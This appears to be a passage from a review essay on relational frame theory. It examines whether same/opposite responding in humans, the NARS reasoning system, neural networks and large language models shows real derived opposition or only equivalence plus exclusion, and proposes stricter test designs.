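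Their last argument is that training children in such relations has raised the children's scores on tests of intellectual ability. Those gains matter for education, but they don't show how the children reached their answers in the relational tasks.

### Three cues and three choices

The best matching-task evidence against exclusion comes from Steele and Hayes in 1991, a quarter of a century before the dispute. They trained some participants with a third cue, DIFFERENT. With physical items, they rewarded participants under DIFFERENT for choosing any comparison except the one identical to the sample.

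In their second experiment, three of the later test trials had the same sample, C1, and the same comparisons, B1, B2 and N3, and differed only in the cue. According to Stewart and colleagues, participants chose B1 under SAME, B2 under DIFFERENT and N3 under OPPOSITE.

Someone who took OPPOSITE to mean "not equivalent" should have responded to it as they did to DIFFERENT. Exclusion can still account for the choices if the participant rules out only B1 under DIFFERENT and takes B2, but rules out both B1 and B2 under OPPOSITE and takes N3. Steele and Hayes had considered this possibility, and wrote that such an analysis would be complicated but "surely not impossible".

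The layered version loses much of the simplicity that made exclusion attractive. To discard B2 under OPPOSITE after choosing it under DIFFERENT, a participant must already treat the two cues as distinct instructions, and the categories "equivalent" and "not equivalent" alone can't explain why.

The reason participants chose B2 under DIFFERENT is less clear. If N3 counts as the opposite of C1, it is also different from C1 and would have been a correct answer too. Participants may have reserved N3 for the more specific cue, much as an English speaker would be unlikely to describe black as merely "different" from white. The three choices therefore show that participants distinguished the cues, but don't fully show what each cue meant.

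These choices don't conflict with the 2021 results. A cue for difference can produce the standard pattern when SAME and OPPOSITE are the only cues in the test. The three-cue trials separate difference from opposition because they include a cue for each relation, and the correct comparison is different for each cue.

### When a related item gains a meaning

A matching test always includes other options, so a participant could choose by ruling them out. Tests of transformation of function can avoid this. The experimenter gives one item a meaning or consequence, then presents a related item on its own and records how the participant responds.

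Dymond and colleagues did this with avoidance. After the relational test, participants saw B1 or B2 in the middle of the screen. If they did nothing, B1 usually led to a disturbing photograph and sound, and B2 usually led to a harmless photograph such as a landscape. Pressing the space bar cancelled either outcome. Participants soon learned to press for B1 and not for B2.

Then C1 and C2 appeared for the first time in this task, six times each. To pass, a participant had to press on at least four C1 trials and no more than two C2 trials. Seven of the eight participants passed, and six of them pressed every time C1 appeared. The eighth pressed for C1 only once. Three control participants had learned to press for B1 but had no training in the relations, and none passed.

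The control group shows that the effect depended on the network, but not that opposition was involved. Pressing for C1 requires only that B1 and C1 are equivalent. One would expect participants not to press for C2 if it were merely outside that class, and a participant who does nothing at all also doesn't press for it.

Dymond and colleagues answered a different objection, that participants might have ignored the sample and grouped the syllables by cue. Someone who did that would have failed the trials with B2 as the sample, which those who passed generally got right. But exclusion also leads to the right answers on those trials, so this reply doesn't rule it out. Dymond and colleagues considered it an advantage that participants either pressed or didn't, because the result was easier to interpret than a physiological measure or a self-report. However, a response with only two values makes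 it harder to separate opposition from difference.

Whelan and Barnes-Holmes (2004), in *The transformation of consequential functions in accordance with the relational frames*, used rewards and punishments in a way that is harder to explain by exclusion. They first made B2 a punisher by pairing it with something unpleasant. Participants then learned the A1 network, in which C2 is the same as B2 and C1 is its opposite. C2 then worked as a punisher and C1 as a reward, although the researchers had not made any item in the network rewarding. The effects held up when the researchers reversed the trained arrangements and then restored them.

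C1 could not have acquired its rewarding effect from an equivalent item, because no other item was rewarding. If C1 were merely not equivalent to a punisher, it should have been neutral. The evidence is weaker when the only choice is between C1 and C2, because a participant would choose C1 whether they were seeking it or avoiding C2. Comparing C1 with a neutral item would distinguish the two.

A scale with more than two steps makes the difference easier to see. In Stewart, Hooper and colleagues (2014), *Transformation of Thought Suppression Functions Via Same and Opposite Relations*, participants learned to respond to certain words or syllables by choosing a button that produced one, two or three electronic peals. For one of these items, B2, the correct button produced one peal. Participants then learned which new items were the same as B2 and which were opposite to it.

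According to Stewart and colleagues' later account, participants always chose one peal for items they had derived as the same as B2 and three peals for items they had derived as its opposite. Two peals also differ from one, so if OPPOSITE had meant only "not equivalent to B2", participants should have been as likely to choose two peals as three. This result is stronger evidence against the exclusion argument than any of the standard matching tests provide.

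It doesn't show whether the participants used the mirror-image rule or the "furthest" rule, because on a three-step scale both rules lead from one peal to three.

Perez, de Almeida and de Rose (2015) made a similar argument using faces in *Transformation of Meaning Through Relations of Sameness and Opposition*. In their network, C1 was similar to a happy expression and C2 was its opposite. They then used the Implicit Relational Assessment Procedure, a computer task that measures how quickly people confirm or reject pairings. Participants treated C2 as similar to a sad face, and their ratings on a scale from happy to sad were consistent with this.

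A face that is not happy could be angry, frightened or blank, so exclusion gives no reason to expect sadness in particular. But those other answers are hard to give on a scale from happy to sad, so someone who knew only that C2 was not happy would probably still rate it towards the sad end. Ratings for several emotions would be stronger evidence, because they would show whether C2 had become sad in particular or just unpleasant.

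The most recent reply to the exclusion argument leaves sameness out of the training. In *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, Sbrocco, Harte and de Rose (2025) trained two chains of five items, each opposite to the next. One chain was A1–B2–C1–D2–E1, where B2 was the word "happiness", and the other was A2–B1–C2–D1–E2, where B1 was "sadness".

In the first chain, A1 and C1 are both opposite to "happiness", so they should be the same as each other. A1 should also be opposite to D2, which is three steps away, and the same as E1, which is four steps away. The results suggested that participants derived sameness from two oppositions, and that their answers alternated between "same" and "opposite" along the chain. Ratings of the items also changed as the relations predicted.

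Sbrocco and colleagues conclude that equivalence, nonequivalence and exclusion can't explain these data on their own. They are right about the usual form of exclusion, which starts from a class built by SAME training, because this study had no such training. For the longer steps from A1 to D2 and E1, they also used a variant of a yes/no test, which makes it harder to find an answer by discarding other comparisons.

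Their design is less effective at ruling out a simpler rule. The words "happiness" and "sadness" encourage participants to put every item on one of two sides. Someone who assumed there were only two sides, with neighbours in the chain on different ones, would produce the same alternation without a separate idea of opposition. Including an emotionally neutral word in the chain might reveal this.

### Building a test that exclusion can't pass

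Passing the standard two-cue test doesn't show that a learner, whether a program or a person, has acquired opposition. Three changes would make the test much more informative.

A designer should train DIFFERENT as a third cue alongside SAME and OPPOSITE, and present the same sample and comparisons under all three, as Steele and Hayes did. If OPPOSITE and DIFFERENT lead to the same spread of choices, there is no evidence that the learner distinguishes them. At least one comparison must differ from the sample without being known to be its opposite, because otherwise OPPOSITE and DIFFERENT have the same correct answer.

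That comparison also needs a third option that was correct in training as often as the others, because a learner can easily discard an option that has never been correct. Suppose A1 is the same as B1 and C1, opposite to B2 and C2, and different from B3 and C3. The experimenter uses B3 and C3 as correct answers only under DIFFERENT, keeps B2 and C2 out of those trials, and makes every item correct equally often. Every test trial then offers C1, C2 and C3.

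| Test trial | A learner that combines relations | A learner that uses equivalence and exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| SAME, sample B1 | C1 | C1 |
| OPPOSITE, sample B1 | C2 | C2 or C3 |
| OPPOSITE, sample B2 | C1 | C1 |
| SAME, sample B2 | C2 | C2 or C3 |

C2 is certainly opposite to A1, while C3 is only known to be different from it, so a learner that combines relations has a reason to prefer C2 and one that uses exclusion doesn't. The learner that uses exclusion would still score 75% overall, because it gets two kinds of trial right every time and the other two half the time. The SAME trials with B2 are the ones to examine, because on the OPPOSITE trials with B1 a learner could choose C2 just because it remembers that C2 was correct under that cue.

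A learner could still pair B2 with C2 just because they share a cue, since both were correct under OPPOSITE. To check, the experimenter can present B3 under SAME and add "can't tell" to the options. B3 and C3 also share a cue, but the right answer is "can't tell", because two items that each differ from A1 may or may not be the same. A learner that pairs items by cue will choose C3. The extra option should be available on every trial, and the learner should practise using it beforehand. A learner that relies on exclusion then has good reason to answer "can't tell" for B2 under SAME, instead of guessing and being right half the time.

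The outcome should also be graded, so that "opposite" and "different" lead to different responses. If the scale runs from one to three peals and the known item has one peal, a learner that confuses the two relations will choose three peals on about half of the trials. The probability that it does so eight times in a row is 1 in 256. As in the experiment by Whelan and Barnes-Holmes, no other item in the network should already have the predicted outcome, since otherwise the test item could acquire it through sameness.

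A fourth step on the scale separates the two rules for opposition that three peals left tied.

| Peals for the known item | Different | Opposite as mirror image | Opposite as furthest away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 or 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1, 3 or 4 | 3 | 4 |

If the known item has two peals, a learner that uses the mirror-image rule will give its opposite three peals, and a learner that goes to the far end will give it four. The physical training has to teach the same rule that the test scores as correct. If the experimenter rewarded only the most distant item, the training taught the learner to answer four, and marking that as an error would be unfair.

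## Learners trained from scratch on derived relations

Adults who take a same/opposite test already speak a language with words for both relations, so researchers can't tell how much of their performance comes from the experiment. A program trained from scratch has no such history, and its designers can account for every trial it received. A reasoning program trained this way scored 100% on derived sameness and opposition. Neural networks trained this way have been tested on sameness alone. They produced few high scores, and a program that only stores which pairs earned a reward and which didn't came close to most of them.

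### A reasoning program that learns rules

The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), designed by Pei Wang, stores statements in a formal language and uses inference rules to derive new ones. Each statement has a frequency f, the share of the evidence that supports it, and a confidence c, which grows with the amount of evidence. When several rules apply, the program follows the one with the highest expectation:

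expectation = c × (f − ½) + ½

Johansson reports that after a single rewarded trial in an earlier matching task, a rule had a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.15, which gives an expectation of 0.575. With the same frequency and a confidence of 0.9, the expectation would be 0.95.

Johansson's *Arbitrarily Applicable Relational Responding in NARS* had already examined how NARS might handle equivalence, opposition and comparison, but the system lacked a way to get from a rewarded choice to a relation between items. For example, if it learns that matching the sample X1 with Y1 on the left earns a reward, that rule covers only one display. Johansson's proposed extension, called acquired relations, splits the rule into a relation between two items (X1 and Y1) and a relation between two places (sample and left). NARS then replaces the particular items and places with variables, so the rule also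 covers other items and layouts. To keep the number of statements manageable, it does this only for rules it has acted on.

In 2025, Johansson, Patrick Hammer and Tony Lofthouse added this mechanism to NARS and ran a same/opposite experiment. On each trial the program received a cue, a sample and two comparisons, all as symbols. The experiment had three phases, each with four blocks of 16 trials.

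| Phase | Pairs | Feedback | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X–Y, Y–X, Y–Z, X–Z | Yes | Teach the program to reverse and combine relations |
| 2 | A–B, A–C | Yes | Train a new stimulus network |
| 3 | B–C | No | Test derived relations |

In the first phase, the program learned X–Y pairs under each cue and then their reversals. It also learned Y–Z pairs and the X–Z pairs that follow from them. From these trials it formed general rules, such as this one, where p, q and r can be any items:

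SAME(p, q) and OPPOSITE(q, r) → OPPOSITE(p, r)

This is one row of the composition table for sameness and opposition. In the third phase, NARS could use this row to answer an OPPOSITE trial with B1 as the sample. It had learned SAME(A1, B1), which it could reverse to SAME(B1, A1). Combining that with OPPOSITE(A1, C2) gives OPPOSITE(B1, C2), so the answer is C2. NARS got every B–C trial right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

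### What the perfect score supports

Memory can't explain the result, since a program that stored whole trials, or only cues and choices, would have scored about 50%.

However, 64 correct trials are less evidence than they seem, because they repeat only four questions. Two cues and two samples make the four questions, and two left–right arrangements make eight displays without changing the answers. A program that picked an answer to each question at random, and then stuck to it, would score 100% one time in sixteen. Testing more stimulus networks would lower that chance, but repeating the same trials would not.

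The pretraining also taught the program how relations combine and, by Johansson's account, covered all four rows of the composition table. Three of those rows would be the same if the second cue meant DIFFERENT instead of OPPOSITE. For example, if p is the same as q and q is different from r, then p is different from r. Only the fourth row, in which two opposites make a "same", distinguishes opposition from difference, and the program received examples of it. Some such teaching was unavoidable, because the other three rows don't determine the fourth. The experiment therefore shows that NARS can extract a composition rule from examples and apply it to new items, but not that it would arrive at the logic of opposition without such examples.

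Turning examples into rules can also go too far. In Johansson's written derivation, the program replaces the names of the relations with variables as well, which produces two rules with identical premises:

R(p, q) and R(q, r) → R(p, r)

R(p, q) and R(q, r) → SAME(p, r)

The first rule comes from combining two sames and the second from combining two opposites. If R is OPPOSITE, the first rule wrongly concludes that p is opposite to r. The expectation formula can resolve this conflict if the program counts counterexamples. After equal numbers of both kinds of example, the first rule has been right half the time, so f = 0.5 and its expectation is 0.5 whatever its confidence. The second rule has always been right, so its expectation is higher. The rule quoted earlier, from the experiment itself, avoids the conflict by keeping the names SAME and OPPOSITE.

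The designers also built much of the relational structure into the program. The cue has its own location, and the program turns a cue and a rewarded pair into a named relation, such as SAME(X1, Y1). It therefore never had to learn that the cue describes how the other items relate, rather than being another item on the screen. The program also replaces items with variables by design, which helps to explain why one family of X, Y and Z items was enough. Repeating the experiment without the pretraining, and then without named relations, would show how much each contributes.

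With only two comparisons, NARS could have chosen C2 for B2 under SAME by ruling out C1, as critics suspect human participants do. Unlike with human participants, though, researchers can read the program's rules. Johansson, Hammer and Lofthouse report that its confidence in the rules for reversing and combining relations stayed high throughout the test. This makes exclusion less likely, but a printed derivation for each choice would be better evidence that the program used those rules. Johansson acknowledges that two-choice trials are easier than the usual human test and recommends using more options.

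The program also scored 100% throughout the second phase, while it was learning new arbitrary pairs, which is more puzzling. It could not have learned from the pretraining whether A1 goes with B1 or B2 under SAME. NARS begins by trying actions at random, which its designers call motor babbling. It had four facts to learn, so the chance of getting all four right at the first attempt was 1 in 16. Even if it had assumed that the two cues never pick the same item, it would have needed two lucky guesses, which had a 1 in 4 chance. A single error would have lowered a block's score to 94%.

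The researchers attribute the perfect accuracy to rules carried over from pretraining, but rules for combining facts can't provide the facts themselves. Perhaps the program was given the correct action at first, or its random first attempts weren't scored. The paper reports accuracy by block and the program's internal confidence, but not its first choice on each new pair or how random actions counted toward accuracy. The test result can still be valid without these details, as long as the program had learned the A–B and A–C pairs by then and every choice in the test was scored.

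Johansson, Hammer and Lofthouse argue that the program must have relied on general rules, since it received no training or feedback on B–C pairs. Johansson defends the pretraining by noting that, in relational frame theory, children also learn from many rewarded examples, and that what counts as emergent is the extension to new sets. This is a fair reply to the objection that pretraining disqualifies the result, because adult participants have had years of such training. But children need many examples partly because they don't know in advance which features of an example matter, whereas the designers of NARS had largely settled this for the program.

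### Carrying an action across a relation

The B–C test covers only choices between items. Johansson's separate theoretical work also covers transformation of function, using the test in which the program learns to clap for B1 and wave for B2.

It requires one more kind of pretraining. The program earns a reward for the same action both when it receives SAME with X1 and when it receives Y1 without a cue. From this it infers that "SAME with X1" can stand in for Y1. Similar training with a different action teaches it that "OPPOSITE with X1" can stand in for Y2. Both cases lead to the same general rule: if p has relation R to q, then the cue R shown with p can stand in for q. The program can then work out what to do for C1 and C2.

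| Cue and sample | Derived relation | Stands in for | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAME, C1 | C1 is the same as B1 | B1 | Clap |
| SAME, C2 | C2 is the same as B2 | B2 | Wave |
| OPPOSITE, C1 | C1 is opposite to B2 | B2 | Wave |
| OPPOSITE, C2 | C2 is opposite to B1 | B1 | Clap |

These answers fit relational frame theory, but the derivation shows less about opposition than the table might suggest. Waving isn't the opposite of clapping, and the program waves for C1 under OPPOSITE only because C1 is opposite to B2, which is already linked to waving. If the program had learned only to clap for B1, the rule would give it no response to OPPOSITE with C1. In Whelan and Barnes-Holmes's experiment, by contrast, an item became rewarding although nothing else in the network was. To reproduce that, NARS would also need to represent how one consequence can be the reverse of another.

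This is still only a derivation on paper, because the same/opposite experiment left out the clapping and waving. It shows that the rules permit an answer, but a running copy of NARS has limited memory and attention, so it must select which statements to process and might not reach the answer in time.

### Built-in knowledge of relations

Other models contain even more built-in knowledge. In *A partially hardcoded computational model of arbitrarily applicable relational responding*, Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer (2026) combined learning from rewards with relational knowledge that they wrote into the program. The model reproduced the relational responding seen in a conceptual replication of Steele and Hayes's experiment.

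Whether hardcoding is a weakness depends on what the model is for. *A Reinforcement Learning Model of Relational Responding* (Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer, 2026), a conference abstract, distinguishes modelling what adults do from modelling how the ability develops. Adults come to an experiment with relational knowledge, so a model of adults may reasonably start with some, but a model of development has to acquire it. NARS falls between the two because it learns the composition rules from examples but starts with the means to represent them.

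The same distinction applies to models of equivalence. In *Equivalence Projective Simulation as a Framework for Modeling Formation of Stimulus Equivalence*, Mofrad, Yazidi and colleagues modified projective simulation, an existing model of learning from rewards, so that it could imitate the emergence of equivalence relations. According to later work, this line of models has reproduced prominent human experiments. The models are therefore useful for studying how training conditions affect the outcome, but they can't show that ordinary reward learning produces equivalence, because their designers changed the learning model to make equivalence possible.

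Neural networks can have a milder built-in bias. *Beyond Transformers for Function Learning* (2023) describes the "relational bottleneck", in which the part of a network that works out the answer receives only the similarities between items, not the items themselves. The Emergent Symbol Binding Network is built this way. The bottleneck makes it harder to memorise particular items, which helps with physical sameness. But it can't be enough for arbitrary opposition, because B2 resembles C2 no more than it resembles C1. The network would also need a record of the trained pairs and a way to combine them.

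### Networks without relational machinery

In *Examining Reject Relations in Stimulus Equivalence Simulations*, Carrillo, Yazidi and colleagues asked whether networks with no mechanism designed specifically for relations would form equivalence classes. They used four classes of six items each (A1 to F1, A2 to F2 and so on), and every trial had one sample and three comparisons.

| What varied | Options |
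|---|---|
| Order of training | Linear series (A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–F); one-to-many (A–B to A–F); many-to-one (B–A to F–A) |
| Source of the options | Select–reject (all from the four classes); select-only (wrong options are dummies); reject-only (the correct option is a dummy) |
| Choice of wrong items | Standard (same letter, so B2, B3 and B4 for A1–B1); biased (any of the 18 items in other classes) |

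The dummies were 24 extra items outside the four classes. These options combine into 18 conditions. In each condition, the researchers trained a feedforward network with 50,000 hidden units, two small transformers and an associative benchmark, making 72 runs in all. They call the transformers BERT and GPT after the designs they follow, but both learned only from the trials in the experiment, unlike the pretrained language models with those names.

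Each learner had to reach 90% in training before taking tests of reflexivity, symmetry and transitivity without feedback. The pass mark for each test was also 90%, and only six of the 72 runs reached it on any test. All six used the biased choice of wrong items, and three were runs of the benchmark.

| Learner | Training | Reflexivity | Symmetry | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Linear series, select–reject | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
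| GPT | Linear series, select–reject | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Benchmark | Linear series, select–reject | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Feedforward | Many-to-one, select–reject | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Benchmark | Many-to-one, select–reject | 0.93 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Benchmark | Many-to-one, reject-only | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

BERT was the only learner to pass all three tests, and it did so in one condition. Its scores are weaker evidence that it had formed equivalence classes than they appear on their own, because the benchmark, which can't derive anything, came within two points of BERT on symmetry and within eleven on the other tests.

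### How rejected items produce high scores

The benchmark stores a number for each pair of sample and comparison. The number starts at about 0.5, changes to 1 if choosing that comparison earned a reward, and changes to 0 if the comparison was a wrong option. In a test, the benchmark picks the comparison with the highest number.

For example, in the linear series with biased wrong items, D1 was the correct choice for C1 during training, so that pair has a 1. All 18 items in the other classes appeared as wrong options for C1, so each of their pairs with C1 has a 0. These are reject relations, learned links between a sample and a comparison that should not be chosen with it. C1's pairs with the remaining items of its own class still have 0.5. When a symmetry test shows C1 with B1, B2 and B3, the benchmark chooses B1 because 0.5 is higher than 0, although it has never learned anything about C1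 and B1 together.

This fails only when the sample is an F item, since no F item was a sample in training. The benchmark then picks at random among three options. One of the six reflexivity pairs in each class has F as the sample, so the expected score is (5 + 1/3)/6, or 0.89. The same reasoning gives (4 + 1/3)/5 for symmetry and (16 + 4/3)/20 for transitivity, both 0.87, if every pair comes up equally often.

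| Test | Expected from exclusion and guessing | Benchmark | Feedforward | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Symmetry | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Transitivity | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The feedforward network's scores match the expected values to two decimal places, which strongly suggests that it was rejecting items from other classes and guessing when the sample was F. The benchmark scored 0.95 for symmetry, above its expected value, probably because of lucky guesses on the F trials.

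The role an item played in training also mattered in simulations from 2023, in which feedforward networks learned A–B and B–C. The two widest networks chose C when given A as the sample, but did not choose A when given C, which had never been a sample in training.

Many-to-one training, where only A never serves as a sample, supports the same conclusion. The benchmark scores 100% on transitivity trials, which all use samples from B to F, but performs at chance on symmetry trials, which all use A as the sample. A learner that had formed equivalence classes should have passed both tests.

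In one-to-many training, only A serves as a sample, so storing rewarded pairs barely helps in the tests. No learner reached 70% on any test after this training. Adults do about as well with one-to-many as with many-to-one training, or slightly better. The A1 network is also arranged one-to-many, which is one reason storing rewarded pairs doesn't help with its B–C trials.

Carrillo and colleagues checked their explanation by training the learners on all the pairs with one sample, testing them, and then moving on to the next sample. The learners were accurate on test trials when the stimulus shown as the sample had already served as a sample in training, but failed when it had appeared only as a comparison.

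### What BERT's extra points mean

BERT scored higher than the benchmark's method can explain. To score 0.95 on transitivity, it must have answered about three quarters of the trials with an F sample correctly, even if it got all the others right. Guessing would have given one third. On reflexivity, it must have got more than 90% of the F trials right.

One possible reason is that transformers represent items differently. The feedforward network has separate inputs for F1 as a sample and F1 as a comparison, and the sample inputs for F1 are never active in training. A standard transformer uses one vector for F1 wherever it appears, so what it learns about F1 as a comparison can affect how it responds to F1 as a sample. For example, it could reverse a reject relation and infer that if F1 was wrong for E2, then E2 is probably wrong for F1. That would explain its success on symmetry and much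 of its success on transitivity. It can't explain its success on reflexivity, because F1 never appeared as a comparison with F2 or F3 as the sample. In that case, BERT may have matched identical items or grouped items by class.

Carrillo and colleagues conclude that the networks' performance was comparable to the benchmark's and that they may have relied on associations instead of forming equivalence classes. The evidence for this is good for the feedforward network in the linear series. For BERT, "comparable" understates a real difference. But BERT's scores fell to 0.09, 0.56 and 0.30 in the same linear series with the standard choice of wrong items. The correct pairs were the same in both conditions, so a learner that had built classes from them should have passed in both. What BERT learned seems to have depended on training that marked almost every item outside a class as wrong.

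Each learner had a single run in each condition, so BERT's result could be due to its random starting weights. In *Testing Stimulus Equivalence in Transformer-Based Agents*, Carrillo and Betancort (2024) ran 12 earlier simulations with BERT and GPT and also drew the wrong options from all the other classes. Both models succeeded only in the linear series with select–reject training. This similar pattern makes a chance result less likely, but it doesn't replace repeated runs of each condition, especially for GPT, whose reflexivity score of 0.72 in the later study could easily change with another run.

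The failures are harder to interpret than the successes. Carrillo and colleagues didn't tune the transformer code's standard settings for the task. They also didn't examine what the networks stored internally, and a network could in principle hold class information that doesn't show in its answers.

The dummies also let a network score 100% in training without looking at the sample. In select-only training, the two wrong options are always dummies, so the network can pick the only option that isn't one. In reject-only training, the correct option is always the dummy, so the network can pick that. Neither shortcut works in the tests, which contain no dummies. The shortcuts were available in 12 of the 18 conditions, or 36 of the 54 network runs.

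This could explain why the networks did worse than the benchmark in the linear series with reject-only training and biased wrong items. The benchmark scored between 0.85 and 0.88 on the three tests, while all three networks stayed near one third. The training trials contained the information needed for exclusion, but the networks could reach 100% without using it. Their failures in these conditions therefore don't show whether they could have formed classes, or what part reject relations would have played. A better design would put the dummies in classes of their own, so that each dummy is correct on some trials and wrong on others.

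The study's best-supported finding is that high scores on tests of reflexivity, symmetry and transitivity can come from stored pairs if training has marked enough items as wrong. BERT's scores could not have shown this without the benchmark for comparison.

### When a test trial is a copy of a training trial

Earlier simulations had a more basic problem in the way they turned trials into numbers. In a fixed-position encoding, each item has one place in a list, which is 1 if the item is on the screen and 0 if it isn't. With the places in the order A1, A2, B1, B2, C1, C2, a trial with A1 as the sample and B1 as the comparison looks like this:

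A1 then B1: 1 0 1 0 0 0

B1 then A1: 1 0 1 0 0 0

The two lists are identical because the encoding doesn't record which item was the sample. The second trial is supposed to test symmetry, but it gives the network the same input as the training trial, so a network that has learned the training trial will pass without deriving anything. Reflexivity can't be tested, because showing A1 with A1 switches on one place, just as showing A1 alone would.

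Carrillo and colleagues explain that this affected a whole series of feedforward simulations from the 1990s onwards. Their own encoding gives each position on the screen a separate list and joins the lists end to end. For the sample and one comparison, it looks like this:

A1 then B1: 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0

B1 then A1: 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 0

Now the trials differ, and the symmetry test is a real one. But the input to a feedforward network contains nothing to show that the A1 in the first list and the A1 in the second are the same item, so the network has to learn the connection for each item separately. This makes symmetry harder for the network than for people in these experiments, who can see that it is the same syllable in a different place. Giving each item a single vector, along with a marker for its position, avoids this problem and also avoids the automatic symmetry of a fixed-position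 encoding.

The same leak would affect a test of opposition. If a fixed-position encoding included a position for the cue, every test of mutual entailment would repeat a training trial, since "A1 is opposite to B2" and "B2 is opposite to A1" would produce the same list. Combinatorial tests would be safer, because B2 and C2 never appear together in training. Before testing, a designer can encode all the trials and check that no test trial has the same encoding as a training trial. NARS stores its pairs in order, so SAME(X1, Y1) and SAME(Y1, X1) are different statements, and it learned from examples that one implies the other.

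### Holding back some of the combinations

*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) offers a way to separate composition from memory without matching-to-sample. It trains neural networks on facts about arbitrary items, such as "x leads from a to b" and "y leads from b to c". A third relation, z, always leads from a to c, but the training data include only some of the z facts. A network can learn from these that x followed by y amounts to z. To answer the rest, it must combine what it has learned or use some shortcut. NARS's pretraining was similar, with X–Z pairs as the worked examples and B–C pairs withheld.

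In another of its experiments, a network learns two separate grids of items that use the same relations, without any training facts about where one grid lies relative to the other. The researchers then make two copies of the trained network. One receives a single fact that links the grids, and the other continues without it as a control. Only the first copy has enough information to answer questions about how items in one grid relate to items in the other.

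The same control would work for sameness and opposition. A tester could train two stimulus networks, ask how an item in one relates to an item in the other, then train one link between them and ask again. The question has no correct answer before the link is trained, so a learner that consistently gives the answer that the link will make correct must be relying on something else, such as the labels or the order of training.

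However, the relations themselves would have to change. In the 2026 experiments, each relation works like a step of fixed length and direction, and combining two relations means adding their steps. Two "same" steps must equal one "same" step, so "same" must be a step of length zero. Two "opposite" steps must also equal "same", so the "opposite" step must be zero too, which makes opposition identical to sameness. A network that represents relations only as steps in ordinary space therefore can't learn opposition, however many examples it receives. It needs an operation that undoes itself when applied twice, such as multiplying by −1 or rotating by 180 degrees.

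## Testing language models and vision-language models

Unlike a program trained from scratch, a language model has already processed many sentences containing "same" and "opposite", including logic puzzles. If a prompt states that ZID is opposite to MEL and MEL is opposite to KUP, and the model concludes that ZID and KUP are the same, it has applied a relation it learned before the test. The answer therefore doesn't show whether the model can acquire such a relation.

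### Cues defined only by examples

One remedy is to replace the relation words. *Talking the Talk Does Not Entail Walking the Walk* (2024) tried this with entailment between verbs. One of its prompts dropped the word "entails" and introduced "Relation F", which holds between X and Y if anyone doing Y is also doing X. But that sentence still states the rule. Roche and colleagues' students had to work out from examples what the exclamation marks and question marks meant, and a prompt can require the same of a model:

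```
1 VEK 1: yes    2 VEK 2: yes    3 VEK 3: yes    4 VEK 4: yes
1 VEK 4: no     3 VEK 2: no     2 VEK 4: no     1 VEK 2: no
1 JOM 4: yes    4 JOM 1: yes    2 JOM 3: yes    3 JOM 2: yes
1 JOM 1: no     3 JOM 3: no     2 JOM 4: no     1 JOM 2: no

pob VEK rik: yes
pob JOM mev: yes
pob JOM tuv: yes
gax VEK sov: yes

mev VEK tuv: yes, no or can't tell?
```

The lines with numbers define the cues. VEK links equal numbers, so it means SAME. JOM links numbers that mirror each other on a scale from 1 to 4, so it means OPPOSITE. The lines marked "no" rule out other readings. If JOM meant "different", 1 JOM 2 would be true, and if it meant "furthest away", 2 JOM 4 would be true.

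The nonwords have no visible relation. Since mev and tuv are both opposite to pob, they are the same, and the answer is "yes". The question offers no other items, so the model can't find the answer by elimination. The tester would ask each of the five questions below in a separate prompt.

| Question | Correct answer | If JOM meant only "different" | Correct answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
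| mev VEK tuv | Yes | Can't tell | No |
| mev JOM tuv | No | Can't tell | Yes |
| rik JOM mev | Yes | Yes | No |
| rik VEK mev | No | No | Yes |
| mev VEK gax | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |

For the swap, the tester exchanges VEK and JOM in the lines with numbers and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, including the facts about the nonwords and the questions. This reverses all four correct yes/no answers. A model that ignores the number lines will answer both versions alike, so it can get at most half of those questions right across the two versions. The tester should also draw new nonwords for every run, although nobody can guarantee that a string is new to a pretrained model.

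A model that passes has learned from examples what each cue means and applied it to items with no visible relation. But it may have recognised JOM as "opposite" and relied on its pretraining for the rest. This would be harder for a model to do if the cue stood for a rule with no everyday name, such as "two places further round a circle of five".

### A battery of 13,640 problems

In *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models*, Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer (2025) used ordinary relation words and nonwords only for the items. They generated ten versions of each of 1,364 problems, changing the three-letter nonwords between versions. Most problems had one to five relevant premises, sometimes with an irrelevant one added, followed by a yes/no question such as "Is COR the same as LOM?" The suggested conclusion was valid in half of the problems, so a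 model that always answered "yes" would score 50%.

The researchers tested two ordinary language models from Meta's Llama family and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, which are trained to reason through a problem before answering. They scored opposition as part of the largest block of problems, although the abstract doesn't list it among the relations.

| Block | Problems | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B |
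|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same, different | 152 | 70.6% | 83.2% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Same, opposite | 488 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 91.1% | 93.6% |
| More, less | 72 | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Before, after | 72 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Contains, is part of | 72 | 92.6% | 98.6% | 86.8% | 98.6% |
| Perspective (I–you, here–there, now–then) | 48 | 86.7% | 92.2% | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| Analogy | 52 | 47.3% | 55.2% | 83.3% | 83.9% |
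| Transformation of function | 408 | 69.0% | 82.1% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

The Llama models did little better than chance on sameness and opposition, while the reasoning models got more than 90% right. But comparing scores across relations directly is misleading, because the blocks contain different mixtures of short and long problems. "Same" and "opposite" can follow each other in any order, so five premises allow 2⁵ = 32 sequences. Two "different" premises in a chain leave the relation between its ends undetermined, so a solvable chain in the same–different block can contain at most one. The published totals fit these rules exactly if the program generated questions in both directions for each chain of two or more premises. On that assumption, 256 of the 488 same–opposite problems had five premises, compared with 48 of the 152 same–different problems and 16 of the 72 about more and less.

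Scores depended heavily on the length of the premise chain. In the same–opposite block, the Llama models fell from near-perfect scores with one premise to chance with the longest chains, while the GPT-OSS models lost about ten percentage points.

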